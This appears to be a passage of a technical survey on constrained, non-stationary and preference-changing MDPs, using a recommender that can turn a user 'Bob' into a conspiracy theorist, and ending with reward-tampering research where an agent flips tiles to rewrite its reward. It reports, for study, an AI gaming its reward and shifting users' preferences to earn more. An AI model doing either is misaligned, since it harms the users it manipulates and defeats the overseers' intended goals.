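$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

Here μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′ and T(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. The balance condition makes the number of times the agent acts in a state equal to the number of times it arrives there. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The solution also gives the policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

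Suppose the system should maximize natural Bob's total while keeping influenced Bob's total at 0 or above. At each of three undiscounted steps, it either shows the content or leaves Bob alone, and the constraint requires it to show the content at least as often as it leaves him alone. The best solution is to do each 1.5 times on average, which gives natural Bob −135 and influenced Bob 0 (own arithmetic). At any horizon, the system has to show the content half the time.

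To carry this out over three steps, the system can show the content once, leave Bob alone once, and toss a coin for the remaining step. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies that make no more randomised choices in any run than there are limits, which here means one coin toss for one limit. A policy that uses fixed probabilities in each state might have to randomise for ever.

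Limits still require a choice between the Bobs. If influenced Bob's total must be at least 0 and natural Bob's is maximised, the system shows the content at one step in two. If the roles are swapped, it shows the content at only one step in eleven. Limits do avoid one difficulty with weights, since dividing influenced Bob's scores by ten leaves the first answer at one half. But they depend on where zero lies. If all of influenced Bob's scores rise by 50, showing the content a quarter of the time meets his limit, while the threshold for the weights does not change (own arithmetic).

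### Prices for a limit

A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, replaces influenced Bob's limit with a weighted term in the objective, so the system maximises natural Bob's score plus λ times influenced Bob's. Leaving Bob alone is then worth 10 − 100λ per step, and showing the content is worth −100 + 100λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.55. Each showing lowers natural Bob's score by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200, so natural Bob loses 0.55 points for each point influenced Bob gains. This matches the earlier threshold, because weights of 1 for natural Bob and 0.55 for influenced Bob give natural Bob a weight of 1/1.55, or 0.645, when scaled to sum to 1 (own arithmetic).

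Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the linear programme has the same value as its dual, in which the prices are the unknowns. For Bob, a price of 0.55 makes either action worth −45 per step, or −135 over three steps, the same as before.

Even the right multiplier does not determine the system's policy. Below 0.55 the system never shows the content, above 0.55 it always does, and at 0.55 every policy is equally good, including those that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. It concludes that standard methods based on such sums can fail, and proposes adding the multipliers to the state so that they change during the run.

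A simple version works for Bob (own arithmetic). The price starts at 0, rises by 0.2 whenever the system leaves Bob alone and falls by 0.2 whenever it shows the content. The system always takes the better action at the current price. The system leaves Bob alone three times, which raises the price to 0.6, and then alternates between showing the content and leaving him alone. Influenced Bob's total stays 200 to 300 points below zero, but his average per step approaches zero as the run gets longer.

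The weight in this scheme is a tool for keeping to a limit that the designer set in advance. It resembles a changeable reward because it is part of the state and the agent's actions move it, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 does not reflect a change in anyone's preferences.

### Limits that stop fitting midway

An ordinary MDP obeys Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it. Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the only optimal policy of a constrained MDP can violate this principle. The problem arises when the process can settle into separate groups of states that it never leaves, and the constraint applies to average frequencies.

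A small example shows how this can happen (own arithmetic). A user will get a job with either free or busy evenings, with equal probability, and keep it for good. A video is worth 10 on a free evening and 4 on a busy one. The assistant may show a video on at most half of all evenings, averaged over the two possible jobs. The best plan is to show one every evening if evenings are free and none if they are busy, which is worth 5 per evening on average.

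Suppose the user gets the job with free evenings and the assistant solves the problem again with the same limit. Its new plan is to show a video only every other evening. If the user had got the other job, the assistant would also have switched to every other evening, from none. An assistant that replans in this way earns 3.5 per evening on average, although it shows just as many videos overall. The original plan is no longer optimal, even though the user discounts nothing and has the same tastes as before. It relied on showing no videos if the user got the other job, and that can no longer happen.

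There are two ways to restore consistency. One is to change the limit for each state the process reaches, as *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) does. In the example, the limit becomes one video per evening for the user with free evenings and none for the other, and the original plan is optimal again. The other is to apply the limit to every run, which Haviv's paper reports avoids the problem. The assistant then shows a video every other evening in either case, for an average value of 3.5.

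The better choice depends on what the limit is for. If it rations a shared resource among many users, the average is what matters, and it makes sense to move the allowance to those who benefit most. A limit meant to protect each user from watching too much fails if it lets some users watch every evening. A limit that changes with events also gives a weaker guarantee, because nobody can know in advance what it will allow.

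### Goals with different degrees of patience

Combining several goals can also produce the time inconsistency that Strotz studied, even if each goal has an exponential discount. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a person who can either work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding up its discounted rewards from play and work.

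| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The person plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so they play again and end up with the worst of the four plans. The sum of two exponential discount functions is not exponential, so Strotz's condition for consistent plans fails.

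Pitis proves that no clever choice of weights avoids this. He asks for a combined preference that satisfies four conditions:

- It obeys the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- It is dynamically consistent, so today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's own ranking.
- If every individual goal is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
- It exists for any set of goals, and every goal has some influence on it.

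No combined preference meets all four, except in very simple problems. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the axioms of rational choice and the condition about indifference imply that the combined value is a sum of the individual values with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency requires the combined preference to discount the next step by some factor γ. Discounting each goal and then weighting must give the same result as weighting the goals and then discounting the sum, so w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. As neither weight is zero, both goals must have the discount factor γ, which contradicts the assumption that their discount factors can differ. Fixed weights work if all the goals share a discount factor.

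His solution is to let the weights depend on the history, multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after each step. In the example, the weights start at 1 and 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works from then on. This adds only one number per goal to the state.

Pitis concludes that the agent has to keep track of its history, but in his example it only needs to know the time step. When the discount factors are constant, each weight shrinks at a fixed rate whatever the agent does, so the extra numbers depend only on time (own derivation). The history matters in his more general version, where the discount factor depends on the state and the action.

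The repaired plan is consistent because the first day's preferences apply to every later day. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and argues against accepting it over long horizons, since people change and should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. His compromise, historical discounting, carries forward a fraction η of the inherited weights at each step and takes the rest from the current ones. He tests it on a person who gradually comes to value occasional play over the first ten steps. With η = 0, this person plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 to the first day's self. With η = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The first day's self would get 3.200 by dictating everything, so sharing control with later selves at η = 0.9 lowers the plan's value to it by about 3%.

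### Weights that change from outside

In that example, the person's preferences shift on a schedule. Computer scientists have studied such shifts since *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005), which let the weights of a linear scalarisation change over time. There are infinitely many possible weights, but a small number of policies may cover them well. Their method stores a few policies, picks the best one when the weights change and then improves it. They tested it on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot choose between two piles of hay. For Bob, the method would need to store only two policies.

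Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to problems with too many states to list in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their neural network takes the state and the current weights as input and estimates a vector of values for each action. They train it on the current weights and on randomly chosen past ones, so that it still acts well when old weights return. They also keep a second memory of past runs with very different results, since runs collected under one set of weights may be useless under another.

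They tested it on a simulated mine cart that collects two ores, sells them at a base and uses fuel. The weights act as prices, which fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. The table gives the average regret per episode, so lower is better.

| Method | New random weights every 50,000 steps | Weights drifting over 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on the current weights | 0.324 | 0.398 |
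| Separate network for each stored policy, with the second memory | 0.191 | 0.746 |
| Network with weights as input, with the second memory | 0.180 | 0.219 |

Storing separate policies works well when the weights seldom change, but it fails when they drift, because no network has time to learn before the weights move again. *Learning What Matters Now* (2025) found a similar contrast with a different learner. All the methods it compared performed similarly while priorities stayed fixed. After a shift, the standard methods struggled to recover, while the context-aware method quickly returned to near its best performance.

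In the mine-cart tests, a random generator sets the weights, which represent ore prices, so the agent can respond to them but cannot affect them. Its training rule also values the next state by the current weights, so the agent plans as if prices will never change. This makes it similar to Strotz's naive planner and gives it no reason to try to change the weights (own inference). *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* does model how preferences change, and includes them in the state. If the agent's actions could affect those changes, the result would be a reward-as-state model.

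In some recent systems, the weights depend on the agents' situation, and so partly on what they did earlier. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), members of a team set their own weights for finishing the task and saving energy and adjust them as circumstances change, while the team's weights stay fixed, for example at 0.35 for the task. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), one network sets another's priorities among goals, and the task of long-term survival shapes those priorities. Both systems have a fixed standard for judging whether a change of weights was good. Bob's designer has no such standard, because the two Bobs disagree about whether the change in him was good.

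The multi-objective model also leaves out which Bob is present at each step. Suppose the system leaves Bob alone for five steps and then shows him the content for five. Natural Bob's total is −450 and influenced Bob's is 0. The totals are the same if the system alternates between the two actions, starting with leaving him alone. But when it alternates, every step after the first goes against Bob's current wishes, because the previous step has just changed them. If each step counts as Bob scores it at that moment, the alternating run totals −890 and the run in two blocks totals 350 (own arithmetic). A designer could add this score as a third goal, but the planner would then need to know Bob's condition at each step and how the system's choices change it.

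## Rewards that change on their own: non-stationary models

A system that tries to act on Bob's present wishes has to predict which Bob will be there at each step. The most common models of changing rewards make such predictions from the date. A non-stationary MDP, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) define it in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, has separate transition probabilities p_t and a separate reward function r_t for each step t. The aim is the same as in an ordinary MDP, with the subscript t added:

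$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

In the inventory problem described in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009), for example, prices and storage costs change regardless of what the shop manager orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) states this as a condition that the rewards and transition probabilities vary "independently of the policy".

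### Adding the date to the state

Any non-stationary MDP can become an ordinary one if the modeller adds the date to the state. The state is then the pair (s, t), every action moves t forward by one, and a single reward function covers all the steps. Similarly, if the state includes the season, one reward function can describe someone who likes soup in January and salad in July. If the planner knows all the r_t and p_t in advance, the usual backward calculation finds the best policy, which generally depends on the date.

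Adding time to the state helps much less when the agent still has to learn the rewards. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that this approach is trivial when the agent can replay the same episode many times, but not when its experience is unique, because the agent cannot explore along the time axis. A program that restarts a video game a thousand times sees the thirtieth second a thousand times, whereas an assistant sees each Tuesday once. With the date in the state, the assistant never visits any state twice, so it cannot learn by trying different actions in the same state. It can learn only if it assumes that what it saw on one date is evidence about the next.

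Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that rewards and transition probabilities can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of time. Their agent has an accurate model of the present, which they call a snapshot, but no forecast of how it will change. It plans for the worst sequence of changes within that limit.

Suppose an assistant has to commit to one of two podcasts for four days. The first scores 10 today, but its score can change by up to 2 a day. The second always scores 7.5. A planner that uses only today's scores predicts a total of 40 from the first and 30 from the second, so it chooses the first. A worst-case planner calculates the first podcast's total with its score falling by 2 a day, which gives 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 28, so it chooses the second (own arithmetic).

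A limit on how fast rewards can change is of little use in Bob's case. His score for conspiracy content jumps from −100 to 100 in one step, which is the full width of the scale, so any limit that allows this jump would also allow any other one-step change.

### Regret and the variation budget

Other research measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the changes in advance. In Even-Dar and colleagues' model, the reward function can change after every step, and an adversary may choose the changes. The transition probabilities are fixed and known. After each step the learner sees that step's whole reward function, including what other actions would have earned.

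They compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The shortfall is called static regret. Their algorithm runs a small learner in each state, which gradually raises the probability of actions that would have done well over the long run. With rewards between 0 and 1, T steps and |A| actions, the shortfall per step is at most

$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log|A|}{T}}+\frac{4\tau}{T}$$

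Here τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. The bound doesn't include the number of states, so it holds for very large problems, but a long mixing time makes it weak. With two actions and a mixing time of 10, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.34 per step after a million steps and 0.034 after a hundred million (own arithmetic).

The best fixed policy can also be a poor benchmark. Suppose a friend, rather than the feed, turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist after five days out of ten, and he stays one whatever the system shows him. If each day counts as Bob scores it that day, always showing the content totals 0 and always leaving him alone totals −450. A system that always shows it therefore has no static regret, even though leaving him alone for five days and then showing it for five would total 550 (own arithmetic).

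Dynamic regret uses the stricter benchmark of the best policy for each step. Cheung and colleagues define it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\rho_t^*-\mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\Big)$$

where ρ*_t is the best average reward per step that a policy could earn if the rewards and transitions of step t lasted for ever. Always showing Bob the content has a dynamic regret of 550 in the example with the friend.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the rewards change completely at every step, since its past observations are then useless. Guarantees therefore depend on the variation budget, which limits the total change. Cheung and colleagues define the budget for rewards as

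$$B_r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|$$

The reward budget is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in reward for any state and action. A similar sum, B_p, covers the transition probabilities. The friend's influence on Bob uses 200 points of the reward budget in one day, or 1 if the designer rescales Bob's scores to run from 0 to 1.

The main result is that the best achievable dynamic regret grows like Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), where Δ is the total change in rewards over T steps. A rough calculation explains the exponents (own derivation, leaving out constants). Suppose the learner estimates each reward from its last W observations. A longer window reduces the random error, which is about 1/√W, but it also includes older observations. If rewards change by Δ/T per step on average, the estimates are out of date by about WΔ/T. The two errors are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3),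 and the learner then loses about (Δ/T)^(1/3) per step, or Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) in total. For a million steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the following figures (own arithmetic).

| Total change | Best window | Loss per step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 steps | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 step | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The guarantee in the last row is empty because no learner can lose more than 1 per step. The average loss approaches zero only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of steps. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses the same condition for web agents whose environment changes, and *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) uses it for choosing among options that keep changing state whether or not the learner picks them.

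Reaching this rate in a full MDP was difficult. Cheung and colleagues found that a learner using a simple sliding window can overestimate how long it takes to get from one state to another. The estimate can grow in proportion to the window's length, even if every state was always easy to reach. They solve this by having the learner consider a wider range of transition probabilities than the data support. The resulting bound grows like T^(3/4), and they also give a version that works without knowing the budget.

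Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, reached the T^(2/3) rate in most settings without knowing the budget. Their method, MASTER, schedules copies of a standard algorithm to run for different lengths of time. Short runs detect large changes, and longer runs can detect smaller ones. When there are a few abrupt changes, the bound improves to about √(LT), where L is one more than the number of changes. With one change in a million steps, the bound is about 1,400 instead of 10,000 (own arithmetic, leaving out constants). *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines when MASTER's bound falls below T, the most any algorithm could lose.

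Low noise makes a reward easy to estimate, but an option may improve while the learner isn't trying it, so the learner has to keep checking options it has stopped using. Zhang (2026) proves this for problems with a single state in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*. To keep up with a user's taste, an assistant must therefore occasionally offer something the user used to dislike.

### A caused change that looks like a trend

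These guarantees assume that the agent's actions don't affect the reward functions. Wei and Luo's environment fixes all T of them ahead of time. If the agent's actions do affect the reward functions, a planner that makes this assumption can perform very badly.

Suppose a system showed Bob conspiracy content at three steps and logged his condition as natural, influenced, influenced. A planner knows how Bob scores each action in each condition, and it looks for the plan with the highest total, scoring each step as Bob would at that moment. It treats the log as a trend over time, with Bob natural at step 0 and influenced from step 1 onwards. Its best plan is then to leave him alone at step 0 and show him the content at steps 1 and 2 (own arithmetic).

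| Step | Bob according to the log | Planned action | Expected score | Bob in fact | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | natural | leave alone | 10 | natural | 10 |
| 1 | influenced | show | 100 | natural | −100 |
| 2 | influenced | show | 100 | influenced | 100 |
| Total | | | 210 | | 10 |

The planner expects 210 and gets 10. Always leaving Bob alone would have given 30, and always showing him the content would have given 100, the most any policy can reach in three steps. The planner mistakenly attributed the change in Bob to the date, when the video at step 0 had caused it. The new plan left out that video, so Bob was still in his natural state at step 1.

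If a friend had persuaded Bob after step 0, the log would have been identical and the plan would have earned exactly 210. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the log because the system took the same action every time. A longer log of the same kind, or logs from a million similar users, wouldn't help.

Suppose the planner tries to correct the mistake by collecting new data. The log from the failed plan records Bob as natural, natural, influenced. Treating this as a trend, the planner leaves him alone twice and then shows him the content once, expecting 120 and getting −80. The next log is natural throughout, so the planner always leaves him alone, and it expects 30 and gets 30 (own arithmetic). Performative prediction studies loops like this one, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. The predictions are now correct, but the planner has settled on a plan worth 30 when another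 is worth 100 by its own measure. Natural Bob would be glad of the result, but if he had been influenced at step 0, the same procedure would have ended with showing him the content at every step.

The variation budget is supposed to describe the environment, but here it depends on the policy, and it does not reveal the problem in the original log. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the budget for that log is 1 however long the system keeps showing the content, because Bob changes only once. This is about as mild as non-stationary data can be. If the system never shows the content, the budget is 0. If it alternates between showing the content and leaving Bob alone, the budget grows by 1 at nearly every step, and the guarantee becomes vacuous (own arithmetic).

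Dynamic regret is also misleading, because it compares the learner with the best actions for the rewards it encountered, and a different policy would have encountered different ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, criticised ordinary regret for this reason. They describe an algorithm that finds and repeats an action to which the environment always responds by making every option equally bad. This keeps regret low, but only by making the alternatives look bad. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what another sequence of actions would have earned, given how the environment would have reacted. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to opponents that adapt to the learner's recent policies.

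For Bob, the two measures disagree about which policy is best (own arithmetic).

| Policy over three steps | Total | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave alone | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Always show | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| Leave alone, show, show | 10 | 110 | 90 |

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every environment that reacts to it. Their proof uses an environment in which the first action determines all later losses, as if one video could change a person for good. If losses depend on only a limited number of past actions, an algorithm can keep policy regret low by repeating each action many times in a row and learning only from the average loss.

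Bob remembers only the last action, so the method applies to him. By my own arithmetic, ten showings in a row give an average reward of 80 if he starts natural and 100 if he starts influenced, while leaving him alone for ten steps gives 10 or −1, respectively. A learner that uses these averages no longer mistakes the change for a trend, but it also learns that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns more reward.

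### When the agent causes the drift

Researchers have long known that an agent can cause the changes it has to adapt to, but most work on non-stationary problems leaves this out. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) classifies problems by which component changes, when it changes, and what evidence of the change the agent can observe, but not by what causes the change. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulator for testing agents, deliberately separates the evolution of the environment from the agent's decisions. By contrast, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) addresses changes that agents cause, and warns that stronger policies may cause larger shifts.

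*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment of the problem in this literature. It calls exogenous change passive, endogenous change active, and a mixture of the two hybrid. In its introductory example, a robot does a task each day by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the reward for both options from the next day on. A method that assumes passive change will have the robot run every day, because running always earns more that day, and will treat the decline as exogenous. If each run reduces all later rewards by 10%, running every day for ten days earns about 65 and walking earns 80 (own arithmetic).

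The OPEN method uses old data to estimate how well a given policy would do if deployed for the next L episodes. It doesn't choose the policy. The data usually come from a different policy, which creates two problems. The old policy took different actions, and those actions changed the environment differently.

Bob's case illustrates both corrections (own arithmetic). Suppose a system tossed a fair coin at each step to decide whether to show him the content, and an analyst wants to use the log to estimate what always showing it would earn. The average score over all showings is 0, because half of them follow another showing and score 100, while the other half follow a step without one and score −100. The analyst should count only showings that follow another showing, which average 100. For always leaving Bob alone, the same correction changes the average from −45 to 10.

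OPEN does this with weights instead of selecting steps. It weights each episode by how much more likely its actions would have been under the new policy, and weights the episode before it in the same way. It then estimates how the policy's performance in one episode depends on its performance in the one before, and uses this to forecast its performance over the next L episodes. Noise in the weighted estimates of earlier performance would make this relationship look too weak. OPEN therefore first predicts each earlier performance from the one before it, whose noise is unrelated, and uses the prediction in its place.

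The method needs two main assumptions:

- The way performance changes has to stay the same over time, and a policy's current performance has to be enough to predict its next one, given what the agent does in between. Bob satisfies this, because his next condition depends only on the last action (own inference).
- The old policy must have had a reasonable chance of taking any action that the new one would take. A log from a system that always showed Bob the content fails this test, since it never left him alone.

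Meeting the second assumption with people can be uncomfortable. For example, a system that has never shown Bob conspiracy content would have to show him some to learn how it affects him.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot, a car whose engine wears out, a simulator of type 1 diabetes and a model of air ambulances in a war zone. They ran 30 trials for each method and rate of change. A standard method that ignores change became more biased as the changes got faster. A method designed for passive change did better, and OPEN did better still, even on the diabetes task, where all the change was passive. OPEN's estimates sometimes became very noisy when the changes were fast. None of the four tests involved a person's preferences, although product recommendations and social media are among the paper's motivations.

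The quantity that OPEN estimates is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=n+1}^{n+L}J_k(\pi)\right]$$

where n is the number of past episodes and J_k(π) is the average reward of policy π in episode k, according to the reward function in force during that episode. For Bob, this means that each step counts as he scores it at that moment. If he has just seen a video, always showing the content is worth 100 per step by this measure, and always leaving him alone approaches 10 per step after one bad step (own arithmetic). The forecast is correct, and a designer who followed it would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist.

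Knowing what causes the change therefore corrects the 200-point error but doesn't settle whose scores should count. Chandak and colleagues didn't face this question, because a worn motor has no preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that adding θ to the state leaves the same question open. In their model, change that nobody's actions can affect is a special case.

### Preference drift in training data

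Language models learn much of their behaviour from comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers collect these comparisons over months or years, and people's preferences may change in that time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one method of training on these comparisons, adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. In its usual form, it treats old and new comparisons alike.

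*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to preferences that drift. The paper tests its version, NS-DPO, on synthetic data and on the language model Llama 2, with different types and strengths of drift. On the synthetic data, NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO. The paper also tests it against a method that uses only recent preference comparisons, a common approach in research on non-stationary problems.

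The drift was built into the dataset, so the model's outputs could not affect it. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can track drift. Assuming that the model does not influence the drift may be harmless if tastes change because of news events, but it is less safe if the people who provide the comparisons also use the model. They may come to prefer long or flattering answers because the model has given them such answers, and a method that favours recent data will then favour tastes that the model helped to create.

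Suppose Bob rates both options on ten days. He is in his natural state on the first eight and his influenced state on the last two, because the system has begun showing him conspiracy content. Over all ten days, leaving him alone averages −12 and showing him the content averages −60, so a system trained on all the data leaves him alone. Over the last two days the averages are −100 and 100, so a system trained on recent data shows him the content (own arithmetic). If a friend had persuaded him instead, the recent data would be the better guide to his present wishes. The designer can't tell from the dates of the ratings whether the system or a friend influenced Bob. To tell, the designer would also need a record of what Bob had seen before each rating, and data on people like him who had seen something else.

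## Models in which actions change the reward, 1971 to 2022

With a record of what Bob had watched before each rating, a modeller could write his taste as a function of his past viewing. Economists proposed such functions long before recommender systems existed. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, reports that Alfred Marshall and Vilfredo Pareto had already seen that experience shapes demand. Concentrated work began in 1949, when Duesenberry and Modigliani used the idea to explain puzzles in macroeconomic data. It is harder to say whether someone is better off when their tastes have changed than to predict what they will buy.

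### A measuring rod that changes

von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, took up the harder part. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and von Weizsäcker (2005) later described the difficulty as having "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". His 1971 paper covered a world with two goods and proved that welfare comparisons are still possible there to a certain extent. Many theorists believed that the result would not extend to more goods.

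He returned to the problem decades later with a general answer based on improvement sequences, which are chains of situations in which the person prefers each one to the one before, judging by their tastes at that point. Such a chain can return to where it started. Suppose someone prefers coffee whenever they are used to tea, and tea whenever they are used to coffee. If they start with tea and pay 1 for each switch, then after ten switches they are drinking tea again and are 10 poorer, although they preferred each switch when they made it (own arithmetic). No fixed ranking of the two drinks is consistent with these choices.

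von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that improvement sequences never run in circles if preferences are adaptive and meet some technical conditions, such as continuity. Roughly, preferences are adaptive if people who would choose coffee over tea still choose it once they are used to coffee. There is then a fixed function that ranks one situation above another when an improvement sequence leads up to it. The result also holds in reverse, so without adaptive preferences this kind of welfare economics fails.

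Bob's preferences are adaptive, since each Bob favours what he already has, so neither Bob would ever move. With only two options, no improvement sequence connects the two situations, and the ranking does not establish which is better (own inference). In this model, the person judges each change by the preferences they hold just before it happens. That rule works well for gradual changes that people choose for themselves, but it does not help evaluate a change that the person would have refused beforehand and defends afterwards.

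### Fixed tastes and growing stocks

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, denied that tastes change at all. A critical article in Mises Daily quotes the paper's claim that "Tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people." Under this theory, someone who comes to love opera after years of listening wanted the same thing all along, enjoyment of music. Their consumption capital has grown, meaning the stock of experience that makes each hour of opera yield more enjoyment. The critic objects that this defines changes of taste out of existence.

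Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the approach to addiction in 1988. The enjoyment a person gets today is u(c, S), where c is today's consumption and S is a stock that past consumption has built up. In a simple version, a fraction d of the stock wears off each day:

$$S_{t+1}=(1-d)\,S_t+c_t$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, half of the stock S wears off each day. On any day, a person either drinks (c = 1), for a reward of 10 − 8S, or abstains (c = 0), for a reward of −12S. A larger stock lowers both rewards, but it lowers the reward for abstaining by more, so the advantage of drinking, 10 + 4S, grows with the stock. The table compares a newcomer with a heavy drinker over three days (own arithmetic).

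| Plan | Newcomer (S = 0 at the start) | Heavy drinker (S = 2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Drink every day | 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 |
| Abstain on the first day, then drink | 0 + 10 + 2 = 12 | −24 + 2 − 2 = −24 |
| Never drink | 0 | −24 − 12 − 6 = −42 |

Over three days, the newcomer's best plan is to wait a day before drinking, and the heavy drinker's best plan is to drink every day, even though that is miserable. The newcomer drinks at the end only because nothing after the third day counts. Over ten days, the heavy drinker scores about −36 by quitting at once and drinking only on the last two days, compared with −60 by drinking every day. The addiction is "rational" in the sense that the person foresees all of this and chooses the best plan.

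This is a reward-as-state model in most respects. The stock S is part of the state, changes with the person's actions, and determines how much they enjoy a drink. But the function u is the same for everyone on every day. A newcomer and a heavy drinker enjoy a drink differently because their circumstances differ, and they would agree about how much each of them enjoys it. With exponential discounting, a person also never has reason to regret a plan.

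Bob's payoff table fits this form if S is 1 when he has just seen a video and 0 otherwise. Always watching again earns the most over three steps, so a rational addict with these tastes would knowingly make himself a conspiracy theorist (own inference). That total leaves out natural Bob's score of −100 for a video shown to influenced Bob, because u(c, S) scores each step only by the tastes the person has at that step. The dynamic-reward MDP also keeps natural Bob's scores for the steps after he has been influenced.

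In Becker and Murphy's theory, the person who builds the stock is also the person it affects. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) adds a second stock, social capital, which other people help to form, and uses it to analyse advertising and peer pressure. A feed that chooses Bob's videos resembles an advertiser in this analysis. His later enjoyment is weaker evidence that he gained than it would be if he had chosen the videos himself.

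According to Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, economists have mostly responded to evidence of unstable preferences by adding arguments to the utility function, such as habits, status or a reference point. This corresponds to enlarging the state until the Markov property holds again. The added arguments improve the predictions, and a single utility function still evaluates outcomes.

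Robert Pollak, who had corrected Strotz's method for consistent planning, objected in the 1970s to using the tastes that habits settle into as a measure of welfare. A ranking built from long-run habits describes where a person's consumption ends up, and may not match what they would choose at any point on the way. Jon Elster's objection in *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns how tastes arise. If people come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour, satisfying their wants is poor evidence that they are well off. This is hard to express in terms of consumption capital, because the fox's indifference and a music lover's trained ear are both levels of a stock. Elster's objection also applies to Alice, whose assistant found it easier to soothe her worries than to help her eat well.

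### Agents that can change their own reward function

Computer scientists met the problem when they considered agents that might interfere with the program computing their reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with an MDP that contains two reward parameters. One is fixed and represents what the user intends. The other, θ_t, represents the reward function that is actually running at step t, and both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change it. An ordinary agent maximises

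$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t;\theta_t)$$

from step k to the last step m, so it can raise its total by changing θ_t to something easier to satisfy.

Their test case is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The grid also has two tiles that flip the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to set both rewards to 1 and then push everything into the goal area.

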